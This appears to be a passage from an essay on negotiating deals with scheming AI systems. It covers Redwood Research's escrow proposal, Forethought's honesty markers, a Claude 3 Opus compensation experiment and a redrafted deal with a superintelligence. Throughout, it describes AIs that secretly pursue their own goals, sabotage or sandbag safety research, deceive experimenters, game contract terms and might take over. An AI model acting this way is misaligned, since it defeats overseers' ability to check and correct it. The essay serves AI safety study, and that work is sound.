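Some exchanges are so short that a misunderstanding hardly matters. Suppose an AI offers to reveal a security flaw in its data centre for a fee. Engineers test the flaw the same afternoon and pay only if it is real. If the AI meant something else by "security flaw", they find out before paying. The two sides need to agree about only one object, which both can examine.

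Many current proposals for deals with AI systems include exchanges like this. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Such an AI will probably fail to achieve its goals, because its developers may replace it with a more capable AI that doesn't share them, and it has little chance of controlling its successor. It could therefore gain by helping people against the successor in return for payment.

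Under the proposal, a developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it is misaligned, report security flaws, stop sabotaging safety research and not try to take over the company. Much of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps until long after much more advanced AI arrives, when people would have better tools to check whether the AI had kept the agreement. The trustees could then release the money for almost any purpose the AI chose, as long as it was not harmful.

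Redwood Research considers people's inability to make believable promises the main obstacle. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sue if nobody pays. Its proposal draws on James Fearon's 1995 paper on the causes of war, which attributes war to private information, goods the parties can't divide, and promises they can't commit to. Redwood Research gives little attention to misunderstanding, which is not one of these three causes, although some of the proposal's terms would need interpretation. For example, an AI might do safety research at 90% of its ability because it finds the work dull. Better tools could reveal this 20 years later, but people would still have to decide whether it counted as sabotage.

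Because an AI may not remember a negotiation, Redwood Research suggests that it write a summary of the agreement, which people could add to its later instructions. They could also train it on documents about the deal. The summary could help with differences in concepts too. If people read it before they sign, they may notice that the AI understands "sabotage" differently than they do.

Three kinds of problem can prevent such deals. There may be too little to gain, because the AI wants things that people can't or won't give. The AI may doubt that the offer is real or that people will honor it. Or people may be unable to tell whether the AI has done its part. The effects of these problems multiply, so a generous offer can partly make up for a doubtful promise, but no offer helps if one side has no chance of getting what it bargained for.

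The things people most want from a deal with an AI vary in how easy they are to check. A demonstration of misalignment is fairly easy to check. Good research on a vague question may take years to evaluate, and a promise not to take over is harder still, because people can't confirm that the AI isn't holding something back. That promise also has to hold for every copy of the AI in any situation that matters, so each copy has to remember it and understand it correctly. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 99.9% chance of reading the promise correctly, the chance that all of them did would be only about 37%.

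So this analysis is mostly about credibility and verification. Misunderstanding can worsen each of the three barriers, though it isn't a separate one. An AI may be unable to say what it wants in terms people know, so the two sides could miss a bargain that would benefit both. A foundation could hold money for the AI until somebody found a way to express what the AI wanted.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* aims to make offers to AI systems more believable. Developers constantly tell AI systems false things to test them, so an AI that receives a real offer may take it for another test. Forethought proposes that a company reserve a pair of markers for statements it guarantees are true. Only a few administrators could use the markers, filters would remove them from everybody else's messages, and a compliance officer would review every use each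 quarter. The company would also promise not to make false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. The draft has some exceptions, including for models that have to withstand any possible input.

The markers would certify that the company believes a statement, but not that the model understands it as the company does, so an honest promise to compensate a model for "harm" could still mislead it about what it will get. Forethought partly addresses this by having developers ask the model questions about the policy, including some that it can answer only by applying the policy. The same test would work for the terms of a deal.

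Of these proposals, Forethought's also contains the most doubt about its own concepts. It is unclear what counts as one AI, which might be a set of weights, a single conversation or a larger system of many copies. Forethought also questions whether "want" and "individual" apply to AI at all. The human concepts may therefore be mismatched, because people may be offering a contract to something that doesn't fit their idea of a party. For this reason, the AI company would keep its models' weights and records of any deception, so that people who understood more could pay compensation later.

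Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, hoping it would then stop deceiving the experimenters. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and that the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objections to Fish.

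This is encouraging about ordinary terms. Claude evidently knew what an objection was well enough to make one, and people could understand it immediately. But the experiment wasn't designed to measure misunderstanding, and it used terms that Claude had seen countless times in human writing. It also doesn't show what the model wants, if it wants anything. Claude might have valued the hearing more than the money, or it might just have produced the kind of answer a thoughtful person would give.

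### From present-day systems to a superintelligence

The emphasis on credibility is reasonable for today's systems. A model that learned from human language can already discuss what "sabotage" covers, and if people discover a misunderstanding, they can correct it and offer another deal. The main difficulty is that people can't give the model good reason to believe them and can't always check its work.

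A superintelligence could make drafting harder even if it understood human terms much better. It would be better at finding plans that satisfy a measure but defeat its purpose. Having it ask people questions would become less useful, because it could predict their answers and word each question to get the answer it wanted. Interpreters would struggle to follow the plans they were judging. People could no longer rely on exchanges whose results they check immediately, since a superintelligence might produce research that passed every test they knew and still contained a flaw.

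Lists of cases might become more useful with a superintelligence, because it could learn more from each ruling about what people meant. This assumes it wants to apply the rulings as people meant them. An AI without that motive could use the same understanding to find gaps between the cases.

The example deal also can't be completed in an afternoon. People could divide it into 1,000 one-year deals and give the AI 0.05% of the universe's resources for each, or half in total. This would limit the harm from an early misunderstanding only if people could withhold later shares, and after its release the AI could probably take those without permission. Each share would also make it stronger. The effect of the books would be hard to detect within a year, because the teenagers wouldn't choose careers until later.

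Short exchanges are more useful before the AI is released from its closed-off world, while people can still call off the deal. They could have the AI apply the terms to thousands of invented cases, explain its answers and carry out small agreements. This would probably let them catch many ordinary misunderstandings.

### The example deal, redrafted

The five methods can be combined, since each covers some of what another misses. A redraft might look like this.

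| Original term | Possible redraft | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent other advanced AI for 1,000 years | For 1,000 years by both sides' clocks, stop any program that passes the attached tests or exceeds the attached limit on computing. Leave the listed medical, weather and household systems alone. A panel reviews the tests and limits every ten years. | Programs that deliberately fail the tests, and people whose enhanced minds would pass them |
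| Human | Everyone alive at the signing and all their descendants by birth, however they change. Attached rulings cover uploads and linked minds. The AI may pause a new kind of being but not destroy it before the panel rules. | Beings that resemble nothing on the list, and what a pause does to them |
| Disturb as little as possible | Use only the listed methods, such as inspecting chip factories. Keep noise in bedrooms below 30 decibels. Never secretly choose what people read. Describe to the panel, in advance, any plan that affects more than 1,000 people. | Harm from the listed methods, and effects that the descriptions leave out |
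| Leave with half the universe's resources | The AI divides the universe into two regions. People choose one, and the AI stays out of it. | Things that people have not yet learned to value |
| Promise | The promise binds the AI and every later version of it. It owes the promise to people even if they can't read its mind or enforce the deal. | Whether any promise binds the AI |

The clause on resources needs the least shared understanding. The AI draws a boundary between two regions and people choose one, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The AI can make the regions equal by whatever quantity it cares about, so it gets half by its own measure. People take the region they prefer, so they get at least half by theirs. Neither side has to know what the other means by "resources", as long as both know where the boundary is.

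However, an AI that can predict which region people will choose doesn't have to divide evenly. It could put everything people currently value in one region, which they would happily take, and nearly all of some unfamiliar quantity in the other. If people made the division and let the AI choose, it could take whichever region had more of the unfamiliar quantity.

The biggest change to the deal is that it no longer says "as little as possible". The AI doesn't have to search all possible plans for the least disturbing one, so flaws in its concept of disturbance matter less. But if somebody builds another advanced AI in a way that the listed methods can't detect, the redraft would make the AI wait for the panel, while the original deal would let it try something else. People would have to decide whether they are more worried about the AI doing too much or acting too late.

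The redraft is also much longer, and it contains new words that the AI could misunderstand, such as "pause", "inspect" and "secretly". Kaarel's worry that precise wording may end up far from the best precise version still applies. But most of the new words have clearer ordinary uses than "disturb", and the AI can refer uncertain cases to the panel. A promise to apply the terms as the signatories meant them could cover some of what the list omits, if the AI is willing to keep that promise.

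The redraft still needs honest descriptions. If the AI reports like a human simulator, the panel will approve plans without hearing about their important effects. The word "affects" creates the same risk. An AI that counts people as affected only when they notice something would have no reason to report a plan that secretly changed a million careers. The redraft explicitly forbids one such plan, selecting teenagers' books, because somebody thought of it before the signing.
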